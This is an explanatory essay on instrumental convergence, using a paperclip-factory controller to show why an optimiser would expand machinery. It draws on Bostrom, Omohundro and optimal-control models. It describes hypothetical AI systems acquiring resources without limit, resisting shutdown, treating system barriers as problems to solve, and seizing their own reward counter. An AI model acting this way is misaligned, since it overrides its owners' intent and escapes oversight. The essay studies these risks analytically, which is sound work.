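# Why an optimiser in charge of industrial machinery would tend to build more and larger machinery, and whether designers can prevent it

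## The argument and the objection to it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. One of its older arguments concerns a computer system that runs a factory, is instructed to produce as much as possible, and can use the factory's tools in any way that helps. According to the argument, the system would do better to start by building more and larger machines than to just run the existing ones flat out, because a bigger factory makes more product in the end. Growth follows from the instruction to produce, even if nobody programmed the system to value growth. The usual objection is that a computer can choose only among the actions its designers give it, so designers who do not want the factory to grow can leave growth off the list.

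The argument and the objection each sound almost obvious on their own. Seeing where they conflict requires a few definitions, which the example of one small factory is enough to introduce.

### A controller for a paperclip factory

A hypothetical factory has ten wire-bending machines, each of which makes 1,000 paperclips an hour. It also has accounts with several suppliers and a workshop where staff use a lathe, a welder and a crane for repairs. The owners install a computer to run the factory and instruct it only to maximise the number of paperclips the factory makes.

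The controller's *objective* is the quantity or rule by which it scores outcomes, in this case the number of paperclips. The controller is an *optimiser* if it compares possible plans and carries out the one that scores best on its objective. The argument does not apply to the many factory controllers that are not optimisers, such as a device that holds each machine at a fixed speed without comparing plans.

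A system pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve something else. This controller's final goal is making paperclips. Keeping wire in stock is an instrumental goal, so the optimiser would stop ordering wire if the machines could run without it.

*Capacity* is how much the machinery under the controller's command can produce per unit of time, here 10,000 clips an hour. *Expansion* means using actions or output to increase capacity instead of making clips. If all ten machines must stop for five hours while the workshop builds an eleventh, they make 50,000 fewer clips. The new machine makes 1,000 an hour, so it has to run for fifty hours, its *payback time*, to make up the loss. Whether building it is worthwhile depends on the *horizon*, the length of time over which the optimiser counts results. The eleventh machine lowers the total if the optimiser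 counts clips only until the end of the day, but raises it if the optimiser counts for a month.

The objection depends on the last term, *action space*, which is the full set of actions a system can take, as fixed by its interface. The owners might connect the controller only to ten speed settings, or they might also let it send purchase orders, issue jobs to the workshop and write to contractors. The best available plan can be very different in these two cases, even if the objective and the horizon are identical.

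### How the idea developed

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave an early version of the argument that doesn't involve a factory. He suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over the whole planet's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. (Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).) A proof is only a string of symbols, but the search for one could use every computer on Earth, as could any other sufficiently long calculation.

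The paperclip maximiser dates from 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, mentioned one on a mailing list that March, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put one into an academic paper the same year. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) is about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first used the paperclips to argue that such a system need not have humanlike motives and that its sole goal could be quite arbitrary. Later in the paper he imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine builds factories, transforming first the Earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

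Eleven years later, Bostrom gave the story an industrial setting. *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI "designed to manage production in a factory", whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom presents the case as an example of *infrastructure profusion*. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains the term as building a disproportionately large infrastructure to serve a simple and apparently harmless goal. The book also includes Minsky's machine, which turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged optimally for computation, and a variant in which the target is just one million paperclips.

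Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special case of another failure in the book, *perverse instantiation*, in which a system achieves its stated goal by means its programmers never anticipated. Bostrom's example is an AI that is meant to make people smile and does so by paralysing their facial muscles into permanent grins. The classification is fair enough, but for a factory the difference between the two failures matters more than the resemblance. The paperclips are exactly what the owners asked for, and all the harm comes from the size of the plant that makes them.

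None of these stories explains why machines with different goals should behave alike. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, offered a general account in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include tendencies to improve and protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

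Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, sets out the reasoning briefly. It starts from any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. According to the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, an agent can lose resources and get nothing in return, by its own standards, unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such weaknesses where the repair did not take too many resources. Omohundro therefore expected capable systems to end up more or less as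 optimisers, even if nobody built them that way.

Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so almost any optimiser has a reason to gather them. Omohundro deliberately chose a mild example, a chess-playing robot, and predicted that it would try to steal resources and resist being switched off unless its designers took great care. He defined a drive as only what happens by default, which leaves room for prevention. But he doubted that operating-system barriers would stop a system from modifying its own code. If the modification served its goals, he said, the system would treat the barriers as "problems to solve".

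Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name, *instrumental convergence*, and a more careful wording. He argued that certain things, which he called convergent instrumental values, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across many goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Under the orthogonality thesis, a very capable system could have a goal as dull as making paperclips, and instrumental convergence predicts how it would pursue that goal.

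Bostrom discussed five of these values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He argued that the last two, which are the ones relevant to a factory, are both useful because they "facilitate physical construction projects". A system whose goal requires building things benefits from engineering that lets it build more quickly and reliably, with cheaper materials and less energy.

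Bostrom hedged this more than popular retellings suggest. Better technology has drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use it, and the benefits have to outweigh them. A system might see no use for a technology, have a final value that rules it out, or discount the future so steeply that investment is not worthwhile. Agents without an easy way to acquire resources, or to turn them into useful infrastructure, "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in more. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An optimiser would likewise build machinery because doing so served its goals, without needing any urge to build.

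Yudkowsky later listed many strategies that he thought were plausibly or probably convergent. The list, *Convergent instrumental strategies*, is a page on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. It starts from a system that, through some error in its making, has the goal of filling as much matter as possible with a tiny pattern resembling a molecular paperclip. The strategies include having factories if the system uses resources repetitively and a separate installation would help to process them. They also include making general factories if different products share manufacturing steps, or if capital costs are so high that the products have to share them, and perfecting the technology that the factories use.

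The argument depends little on what the machinery produces. An entry about pipes illustrates this with Yudkowsky's view that strong, rigid pipes are a sign of intelligence, even to an observer with no idea what flows through them. When the most efficient layout of a factory stays the same over time, it makes sense to build it from something rigid. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, extends the idea to a huge alien structure full of cables carrying high-voltage current. A visitor could not tell whether the aliens were making cars or computers, but could still infer that somebody had built the structure for a purpose, because efficient manufacturing tends to involve moving materials from one place to another whatever the final product is.

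### The six premises

Applied to the paperclip controller, the argument needs these premises:

1. More output always scores higher. There is no number of paperclips beyond which another one adds nothing.
2. The system plans over a long horizon.
3. Its tools can make or obtain tools. The workshop can build a wire-bending machine, or the suppliers will sell one.
4. New machines pay back within the horizon.
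5. The necessary actions are available. The controller's action space contains the commands that would get a machine built or bought.
6. Nothing in the objective charges for expansion. The score counts paperclips and subtracts nothing for machines, land or power.

The conclusion is that the best plan includes expansion.

The conclusion follows from comparing plans in pairs. For any plan that only runs the ten existing machines, the controller has an alternative that is identical except that some early hours go into building an eleventh machine (premises 3 and 5). The alternative yields more paperclips before the horizon ends (premises 2 and 4). It therefore scores higher, because more paperclips raise the score (premise 1) and the extra machine doesn't lower it (premise 6). The same comparison applies to every plan without expansion, so no such plan can be the best one, and an optimiser by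 definition carries out the best plan it finds.

Once the optimiser has eleven machines, it makes the same comparison again, and it keeps choosing to build another as long as the premises hold for the next machine. It stops when, for example, steel runs out or too little of the planning period remains for another machine to make up for the resources used to build it. The same reasoning applies to larger machines. If one big machine makes more clips than several small ones built with the same resources, the plan with the big machine scores higher.

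Most of the premises correspond to conditions that earlier writers had stated or implied. Bostrom's exceptions for steep discounting and for high costs are cases where premise 2 or premise 4 fails. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on his book, noted in *Superintelligence 12* (2014) that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should both make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. A workshop that can make one more wire-bending machine is a modest case of premise 3. The extreme case is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself out of whatever it finds. Bostrom used it to argue that a sufficiently advanced system could acquire the resources of many galaxies through a single successful launch.

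The premises also assume less than the stories do. The system must be able to find the better of two production plans, but it need not be superintelligent. Nor does it need ambition or a will to dominate, the sort of psychology that Steven Pinker, in a passage Grace quotes, criticised such scenarios for projecting onto machines.

### The objection

The objection denies premise 5. Someone who raises it can accept the other five premises, and even that a bigger factory would score higher. But the "best plan" is always the best of the plans that the system can carry out. If the controller can only set the speeds of ten machines, no sequence of its commands builds another one, so its best plan is to run those ten well, and a cleverer controller would only find better speeds.

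Jan Broersen's *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) uses the standard illustration, a chess program. The program's goal has meaning only relative to the moves its designers defined, and no amount of extra computing power will lead it to look for a way to win outside those moves.

Someone who denies premise 5 can leave the objective as crude as the owners wrote it and rely on the list of commands. Giving the system a better goal is a different proposal, which Danaher discusses as the "careful programming objection". It holds that, with enough care, programmers could ensure that an AI has only benign final goals and pursues them only in safe ways. In the paperclip factory, this would mean changing what the controller scores, and so disputing premises 1 and 6.

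Omohundro also used chess as an example and drew the opposite conclusion, but he was describing a different kind of machine. His robot selects actions in the world and is scored on its chess, while the chess program selects only moves on a board. A controller with ten speed settings is plainly like the chess program. One with a purchasing account is harder to classify, because it may be able to use the same form to order wire and to order lathes, which can make parts for more machinery.

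## Why the best production plan builds machines first, and larger ones

Comparing plans in pairs shows that the controller should expand, but it doesn't show how long the controller should build before making any paperclips, or how much it would gain. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time to get the best total result, gives exact answers to both questions for a simple factory.

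### Reinvest everything, then produce

*Notes on Optimal Control Theory* (Calogero, 2020), a set of university lecture notes, poses the question as a problem of business strategy. A factory makes a single good, and at every moment its owners choose what share of the output to reinvest in enlarging the factory and sell the rest. Their goal is the largest possible total sales by a fixed date.

Call the factory's capacity x, the share of output it reinvests u, and the horizon T. Capacity then grows at the rate

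x′ = k·u·x

and the aim is to maximise the total of (1 − u)·x, the output left over for sale, from time 0 to time T. The constant k is the amount of new capacity that one unit of output buys. Its inverse, 1/k, is the payback time, so a k of 0.5 per year means a payback time of two years. This is a crude model. It assumes that the owners can reinvest any amount, however small, that new capacity starts work at once, and that k stays the same however big the factory gets. No real factory meets all three conditions.

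Suppose that s years remain. If the owners sell one unit of output, it adds 1 to the total. If they reinvest it, it becomes k units of capacity, which make k·s units in the time left. Reinvesting is therefore better whenever k·s is greater than 1, or equivalently when more than one payback time, 1/k, remains. The same is true of every unit, so the best plan is to reinvest all output until T − 1/k and sell all of it afterwards. If the horizon T is no longer than one payback time, the factory should never expand.

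The formal proof uses the maximum principle, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin laid out around 1950. Schrimpf and Kasahara (2020), in *Optimal Control*, trace the interest in such problems at the time to questions like how to launch a satellite on the least fuel. The principle assigns a shadow price, λ, to each moment: the amount that one extra unit of capacity at that moment would add to the final total. The best u at any moment is the one that maximises

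(1 − u)·x + λ·k·u·x

which is the output sold now plus the value of the capacity added now. If kλ is above 1, the expression is largest at u = 1, and if kλ is below 1, it is largest at u = 0. At time T the shadow price is zero, because capacity left over at the end makes nothing that counts. Working backwards from there, λ equals the time remaining for as long as the factory only sells, so it reaches 1/k exactly one payback time before the end. Earlier than that it is higher still, and the factory reinvests all the way back to the start.

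Calogero solves the case k = 1, and Schrimpf and Kasahara get the same answer for an economy that divides its output between saving and consumption. Any other k reduces to their case if one counts time in payback times instead of years. When kT is above 1, capacity multiplies by e^(kT − 1) during the growth phase, and the enlarged factory then sells for 1/k years. A factory that starts with a capacity of 1 therefore sells a total of e^(kT − 1)/k. Over ten years, that total depends heavily on k:

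| k (per year) | Payback time | Expansion stops | Capacity by then | Total sold | Total without expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | after year 8 | 54.6 | 109.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | after year 5 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | never starts | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With a two-year payback time, this plan gives the owners 109 years' worth of the original factory's output in ten years. After seven years, the factory would have 33 times its original machinery and would have sold no paperclips. A factory that reinvested half its output throughout would sell only about 22 years' worth in total.

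The order of building also matters if some machines make machines and others make the product. Calogero models an economy with growth constant α, in which investment can go to either a capital-goods sector or a consumer-goods sector and the aim is to maximise total consumption. If the horizon is longer than 2/α, the best plan puts all investment into capital goods until 2/α before the end, and then all of it into consumer goods. The switch comes earlier than in the one-sector factory because a new machine tool has to build another machine before anything reaches a customer. With α = 0.5, a ten-year horizon and both sectors starting at 1, total consumption is about 90, compared with 35 if all investment goes into consumer goods from the start. A paperclip controller in this position would invest only in machine tools for six years before it ordered any more wire-bending machines.

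Building machines first can be the best plan even without exponential growth. In the paperclip factory, production stops for five hours whenever a machine is built, so each new machine means more lost production than the one before, and capacity grows by a fixed amount every five hours instead of a fixed percentage. Over a 30-day month, the controller still does best by adding 67 machines in the first fourteen days and running all 77 for the remaining sixteen. The factory makes 29.6 million paperclips that way, compared with 7.2 million if it never expands.

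### Wear, discounting and plans with no end date

Real machines wear out, and an optimiser may also discount the future, counting next year's paperclips for less than this year's. In the reinvestment model these have the same effect on the plan, so one can add the two rates together and call the sum d. Expansion then pays as long as the time remaining is longer than

−ln(1 − d/k)/d

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is always longer than the simple payback time, and if d is as high as k, no horizon is long enough.

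How much this matters depends on how good the investment was. At k = 0.5, a combined rate of 10 per cent a year means that expansion should stop 2.2 years before the end instead of 2. The ten-year total falls from 109 to about 45, but a factory that never expands would produce a total of only 6.3. At k = 0.2, expansion has to stop almost seven years before the end, and it raises the total only from 6.3 to 6.8.

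A designer could therefore prevent expansion by giving the system a very high discount rate. If the payback time is two years, wear and discounting together must come to at least 50 per cent a year. But an optimiser with such a high rate would also let the factory run down, because replacing a worn-out machine is the same investment as adding a new one.

Without an end date, no best plan exists if k is above the discount rate ρ. Ignoring wear, a plan that reinvests all output for S years and then sells all output for ever scores e^((k − ρ)S)/ρ. With k = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the score is 10 for a factory that starts selling at once, 546 for one that waits ten years and about 29,800 for one that waits twenty. Every plan that eventually sells something scores lower than one that starts selling later, but a factory that waits for ever sells nothing and scores zero. The economist Tjalling Koopmans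 called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

Without discounting, several different plans can have infinite totals, so their totals cannot rank them even when an analyst would clearly prefer one (Dobell, 1969, *Some Characteristic Features of Optimal Control Problems in Economic Theory*). Economists proposed an "overtaking" criterion, which prefers one plan to another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always at least as high. This makes it possible to rank the plans, but it does not get the factory to sell anything, because a plan that waits longer to sell eventually overtakes one that waits less.

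Something similar can happen to a controller with a finite horizon. Many industrial controllers plan over a fixed window, carry out only the first step, and then plan again with the window moved forward. With k = 0.5 and a ten-year window, every new plan is to build for eight years and then sell for two. Each plan is the best one for its window, but selling is always eight years away, so the factory never delivers anything.

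Diminishing returns normally prevent this in economic models. The economist Pavel Potužák notes that if people postponed consumption without end, the accumulated capital should eventually lower its own yield. Schrimpf and Kasahara work through a standard growth model in which each additional machine adds less output than the last, and capital settles at the level where the yield on one more unit equals the depreciation rate plus the discount rate. If machinery loses 10 per cent of its value a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent, expansion continues until another $100 of machinery would add only $15 of output a year. Dobell reports that when the horizon is long but finite, the best path has a "turnpike" property: it moves towards this level, stays near it for most of the period and leaves it only towards the end.

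Diminishing returns limit growth, but the limit can be far off. If wire is scarce, returns to extra wire-bending machines fall quickly and the factory stays small. But if the controller can also invest in wire mills and mines, returns fall more slowly, and the same objective leads to a much larger plant.

### Why the machines get larger

So far, capacity has been a single number, so ten small machines have counted the same as one large machine with the same total output, but in practice they seldom cost the same. Since the 1940s, chemical engineers have used the six-tenths rule to estimate the cost of a plant from that of a smaller one. Under this rule of thumb, cost rises roughly as capacity to the power of 0.6. A plant with ten times the capacity therefore costs about four times as much, or about 60 per cent less per unit of capacity.

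Much of the saving comes from geometry. A tank's volume grows with the cube of its width, but the area of its walls grows only with the square. If the walls stay equally thick, ten times the volume takes about 4.6 times the steel. Other costs hardly rise, since a large reactor may need no more sensors, valves or operators than a small one. The exponent relating cost to capacity differs between kinds of equipment, and 0.6 is only a rough average.

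Cheaper capacity means a higher k. Suppose k is 0.2 for small machines. At ten times the size, a unit of capacity costs about 40 per cent as much, which raises k to 0.5. The payback time drops from five years to two, and the ten-year total rises from 13.6 to 109. The figure of 109 is somewhat too high, because a large machine produces nothing until it is finished. If each new machine is as big as the entire original factory, the total is about 62, which is still more than four times the total for small machines.

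The rule has limits. The walls of a pressure vessel have to get thicker as the vessel gets wider, so a larger one saves no steel per unit of volume. A structure's weight grows with the cube of its size while the strength of its supports grows with the square, so beyond some size it cannot hold itself up. Large parts also have to fit under bridges and through tunnels, unless the builders make them on site. The saving also disappears if the plant runs too far below capacity. A plant with ten times the capacity has to run at about 40 per cent of it to match the capital cost per unit of output of small plants that run full.

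Lead time also counts against larger machines. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, find that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. In the reinvestment model, a two-year delay between paying for capacity and using it cuts growth at k = 0.5 from 50 per cent a year to about 28 per cent. Small machines with a k of 0.28 would give the same growth if they could start work immediately.

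Small modules are better where this effect is strong, or where makers learn quickly from producing many identical units, as with solar panels. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough 2025 research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, predicts that small machines will eventually have the advantage. Bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, and small objects have more surface for their volume, so they can take in more material per unit of mass. One commenter on the note's LessWrong version asked why a superintelligence would go through a phase of large robots at all, if tiny machines might be easier to develop.

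The argument for larger machinery is therefore weaker than the argument for more of it. An optimiser would pick whatever size makes capacity grow fastest. For tanks, furnaces and chemical plants that often means big units, while assembly plants seem to grow mainly by duplicating equipment. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid robots need about as much factory floor per unit as cars do. Making ten million robots a year would take some 110 million square feet, or about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with many production lines running side by side.

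### A factory that builds itself

All these calculations take k as given. The highest possible k depends on how much of its own machinery an automated factory can make, and how quickly. A NASA summer study examined this in 1980 by designing a factory for the Moon that would enlarge itself.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-ton "seed" factory, roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, that would land and spend a year setting itself up as a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for the floor, and mining robots would dig around the edge. One section of the factory would extract metals and other elements from the soil, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make 100 tons of its own components a year, which amounts to a k of 1 and a payback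 time of one year.

If each copy of the seed built only its own replica, there would be 512 of them ten years after landing, with an output of about 51,000 tons a year. But if machines work together on the next unit, they can finish it and put it to work sooner. On that assumption, Freitas and Zachary calculate an output of about a million tons a year after ten years. After eighteen years of uninterrupted growth, output would pass four billion tons a year, which they estimate is roughly the annual industrial output of all humanity.

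Like the mathematical solution, the schedule they thought best was to "bootstrap" first and then produce. But their factory would grow only until its capacity met current demand, and would grow again only if demand rose, so its objective would in effect have an upper limit. They also preferred a single growing factory to a population of copies, though copies would be useful for reaching remote areas, or as insurance against local accidents and exhausted ground. The seed could not be made arbitrarily small, because some of its equipment was already close to the size below which it would stop scaling down in proportion. For instance, the smallest practical acid-leaching plant for this purpose weighed about a ton.

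The factory would have imported some of its parts from Earth. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90 to 96 per cent self-sufficiency was attainable. Engineers called the imports "vitamin parts", and they might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Zachary show why the last few per cent are hard to supply locally. A factory built from 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of new machinery to obtain all of them. If it used the 84 elements that American industry uses, it would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms. In either case, processing 2 to 14 kilograms would supply more than nine-tenths of the material.

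Importing a few per cent of its mass costs a small factory little, but the cost becomes very large as the factory grows. A factory adding a million tons to itself in a year would need 40,000 to 100,000 tons of vitamins, the parts it cannot make, or 400 to 1,000 times the mass of the original seed. Unless it could make these parts itself, its growth would depend on how much its suppliers could send. The same is true of a factory on Earth that builds its own frames and motors but buys its chips.

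Geometry could also slow the growth. When units sit side by side on a flat surface, those in the middle run out of room to build, and growth becomes quadratic instead of exponential. Freitas and Zachary reply that internal transport channels could keep the middle supplied. They call their figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. Their closest real example was a factory that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open, where robots supervised by 100 people would make other robots. The company expected annual output to grow from $70 million to $300 million within five years, which is fast for a business but far slower than the growth in the lunar plan.

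Alex Ellery made the financial case for self-replicating machines in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017). Net present value is the sum of a project's future profits after discounting. A project with fixed capacity earns a fixed revenue, so its distant years add almost nothing to that sum. A self-replicating machine can multiply its capacity faster than discounting reduces the value of its output. In Ellery's example, each machine makes two copies per generation, so thirteen generations give more than two million machines. At six months per generation, this takes about six and a half years. Tripling twice a year is far faster than any ordinary discount rate; Ellery gives 10 per cent as the average return on investments over the previous fifty years.

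The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that somebody already has the machine. Ellery had 3D-printed parts of electric motors but had not yet printed any electronics. The paper estimated that a prototype would take six years and $12–15 million, and a version fit for the Moon another two to three years. It also reported that the project had failed to attract investors because it was too far from the market. The calculation also leaves out demand. Two million factories would not earn two million times as much as one, since prices would fall long before that many were built.

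### The "industrial explosion"

Forethought applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. It uses the term *industrial explosion* for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In its note, Forethought assumes that AI can already do the thinking, and divides the explosion into three overlapping stages.

At first, AI directs human workers. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the productivity of the best ones about doubles output, and bringing ordinary firms closer to the best firms triples it. People who move from office jobs to manual work might double the workforce. Together these changes give a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. In the next stage, robots replace the human workers, and growth can compound. In the last stage, nanotechnology, atomic-scale machines do the building.

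For the robot stage, Forethought estimates how long the stock of robots and other machinery would take to double. One of its two methods amounts to measuring k. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to about 48 per cent of its physical capital, which Forethought reads as a doubling time of about two years. Two years is strictly the payback time, and capital compounding continuously at this rate would double in about 1.4 years. Human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of producing that capital, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to make up for this. It then assumes that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

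The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought considers this too optimistic, because rapid growth would require new factories, which would be enormously expensive to build in weeks. Allowing for that raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one. The note's main text suggests a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years".

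Either figure would be a big change, since the most recent doubling in the world's robots took six years. Forethought expects the pace to increase further as production gets cheaper with experience, and thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. It bases this partly on biology, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and partly on extending a learning curve over a billionfold increase in robot production. Forethought admits that it has no trustworthy data on the learning curve for robots, and that a single type of equipment that improved more slowly could hold back everything else. The estimate of days is closer to a guess than the estimate of about a year, which rests on measured prices and output.

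Denain and Rivière start from existing supply chains. They assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. They estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, largely for research and marketing, with output doubling every six months. The part that most limits production is the precision reducer, a gear unit that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, so the entire world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

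Wartime production shows how far a determined effort can push such limits. American production of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and by 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing by a factor of 4.65 a year, but the industry still took four years to build. Based on such cases and their study of parts and factories, Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Much of the first year would go into building factories. The reducers are like the lunar factory's vitamins, except that manufacturers know how to make more reducers.

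Few people have checked estimates of this kind. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is working out how long advanced AI would need to develop particular physical technologies. Opinions differed widely in the LessWrong replies to *The Industrial Explosion*. Some readers thought its estimates were much too slow, and one of them objected to treating biological growth as the fastest possible, since a superintelligence could probably design something better than evolution had.

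Others thought the note covered energy and raw materials too briefly. One critic cited Amdahl's law, a principle from computing which says that if only part of a process gets faster, the rest limits the overall gain. For example, if mining and smelting took up a fifth of the time needed to build a factory and did not speed up, even instant assembly would make the whole process only five times faster. The critic also expected the price of materials to soar as soon as robot factories needed them in bulk. Forethought holds that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or mined better. A commenter answered that for most of human history, populations were as large as the land could feed.

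The most concrete objection is that a solar-powered factory has to make panels for its successor, and each panel needs time to collect as much energy as it took to make. This energy payback time sets a minimum for the doubling time, however clever the controller is. Another commenter replied that no law of physics requires this minimum to be as long as a year, and pointed out that duckweed, which also lives on sunlight, doubles within days. The objection may be right about present-day panels, and the reply about what is possible in principle. Even with a payback time of a year, though, building first is the better plan for any horizon longer than a year.

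## Which objectives reward expansion

In the reinvestment model, each unit of output adds the same amount to the score, however many units there already are, and machinery subtracts nothing from it. These are premises 1 and 6. The owners can make either premise false by rewriting the objective, without changing the controller's commands, but rewrites that look equally modest can have opposite effects on the size of the factory.

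### Profit, quotas and deadlines

Suppose the owners of the ten-machine factory tell the controller to maximise profit instead of output. Ten machines make 10,000 clips an hour, which sell at $15 per thousand. Each extra thousand an hour lowers the price per thousand by 50 cents on all clips sold, and wire and power cost $4 per thousand. Profit is then $110 an hour with ten machines and peaks at $128 with sixteen. If a machine costs $2,000 and the controller plans over 1,000 hours, a new machine is worth buying only if it adds more than $2 an hour to profit. The fourteenth is the last one that does, so the controller adds four machines and stops.

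The controller stops because of the paperclip market, but its objective has no ceiling, since another dollar always adds to the score. It would next consider making staples, finding cheaper wire, or buying the competitors whose sales keep the price down, and it would expand wherever an investment paid back in time.

A quota caps the score, but it can still reward expansion if the deadline is short. Suppose a workshop has one machine that makes 100 clips a day, and its controller scores 1 if it fills an order for 1,000 clips on time and 0 if it doesn't. With ten days, the existing machine is just enough. With five days, the workshop needs 200 clips a day, so it needs a second machine. If new machines take a day to install, it needs three machines in total, because the old one makes only 100 clips on the first day and the remaining 900 require 225 a day over the other four.

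An instruction to finish "as soon as possible" rewards expansion more than any of these deadlines. One extra machine, ready after the first day, cuts the job from ten days to five and a half. Nine extra machines cut it to just under two days, and ninety-nine to about 1.1. Each additional machine saves a little more time, so even a small order gives the optimiser a reason to keep building.

If there is plenty of time, an optimiser with a quota scores 1 whether it fills the order with one machine or fifty. Any penalty for machinery, however small, makes one machine the better choice, but without a penalty the result depends on how the programmer resolved ties. This assumes that the system works to the quota, and some language models continue past a target they have already reached.

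### One million paperclips

Real machines break down, which restores the incentive to build even when the deadline is generous. If the workshop's machine has a 5 per cent chance of failing before it finishes the order, the chance of filling the order is 95 per cent. A spare raises this to 99.75 per cent, and a second spare to almost 99.99 per cent. An optimiser that scores 1 or 0 maximises its chance of scoring 1, so it has reason to build both spares and then a third.

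Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point about an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. Extra pink cars add nothing to its score, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing at least one ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance. If every plan has a slightly more reliable alternative that takes slightly more energy, the AI has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

In Bostrom's one-million-paperclips variant of infrastructure profusion, an AI that has to make at least a million paperclips keeps making them after it reaches the target. Its cameras and counters could be wrong, and a sensible Bayesian agent, one that adjusts its probabilities to the evidence, "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, in the passage Danaher quotes for IEET. So it makes more paperclips as insurance, and Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to look for obscure ways in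 which it might have fallen short. Asking for fewer paperclips doesn't help. *Superintelligence 12* describes the same behaviour in an agent that wants only ten. A range such as 800,000 to 1.5 million doesn't help either, because the agent cannot be certain that its total is within it.

An objective can reward expansion without mentioning a product. Bostrom also considers an AI that maximises its own reward signal, which could seize the circuit that carries the signal and hold the signal at its highest value. A factory controller scored by the reading on a clip counter could likewise seize the counter and hold the reading at its maximum, and would then have a use for any resources that helped keep it there.

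The EA Forum's *Infrastructure profusion* uses the term only for cases that take over large parts of the accessible universe and damage humanity's long-term potential. A workshop with two spare machines would not qualify. How far a system expands depends on whether anything makes it stop. In Bostrom's version nothing does, because the system loses nothing by continuing to check whether it has met its goal.

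Suppose instead that filling the order is worth $10,000 on the controller's scale, and that after the initial count there is a 1 per cent chance some clips are missing. Each recount has a 90 per cent chance of finding any remaining shortfall, and the controller then supplies the missing clips at negligible cost.

| Recount | Chance of a shortfall beforehand | Expected loss it removes |
|---|---|---|
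| 1 | 1 in 100 | $90 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | $9 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 cents |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 cents |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 cents |

If recounts are free, the controller never stops recounting, because each recount removes some expected loss. If a recount costs one cent, the controller makes only four, and at a thousandth of a cent it makes only seven. A high enough price also keeps the controller from buying the spare machines. The first spare adds 4.75 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $475, so the controller wouldn't buy it at $2,000.

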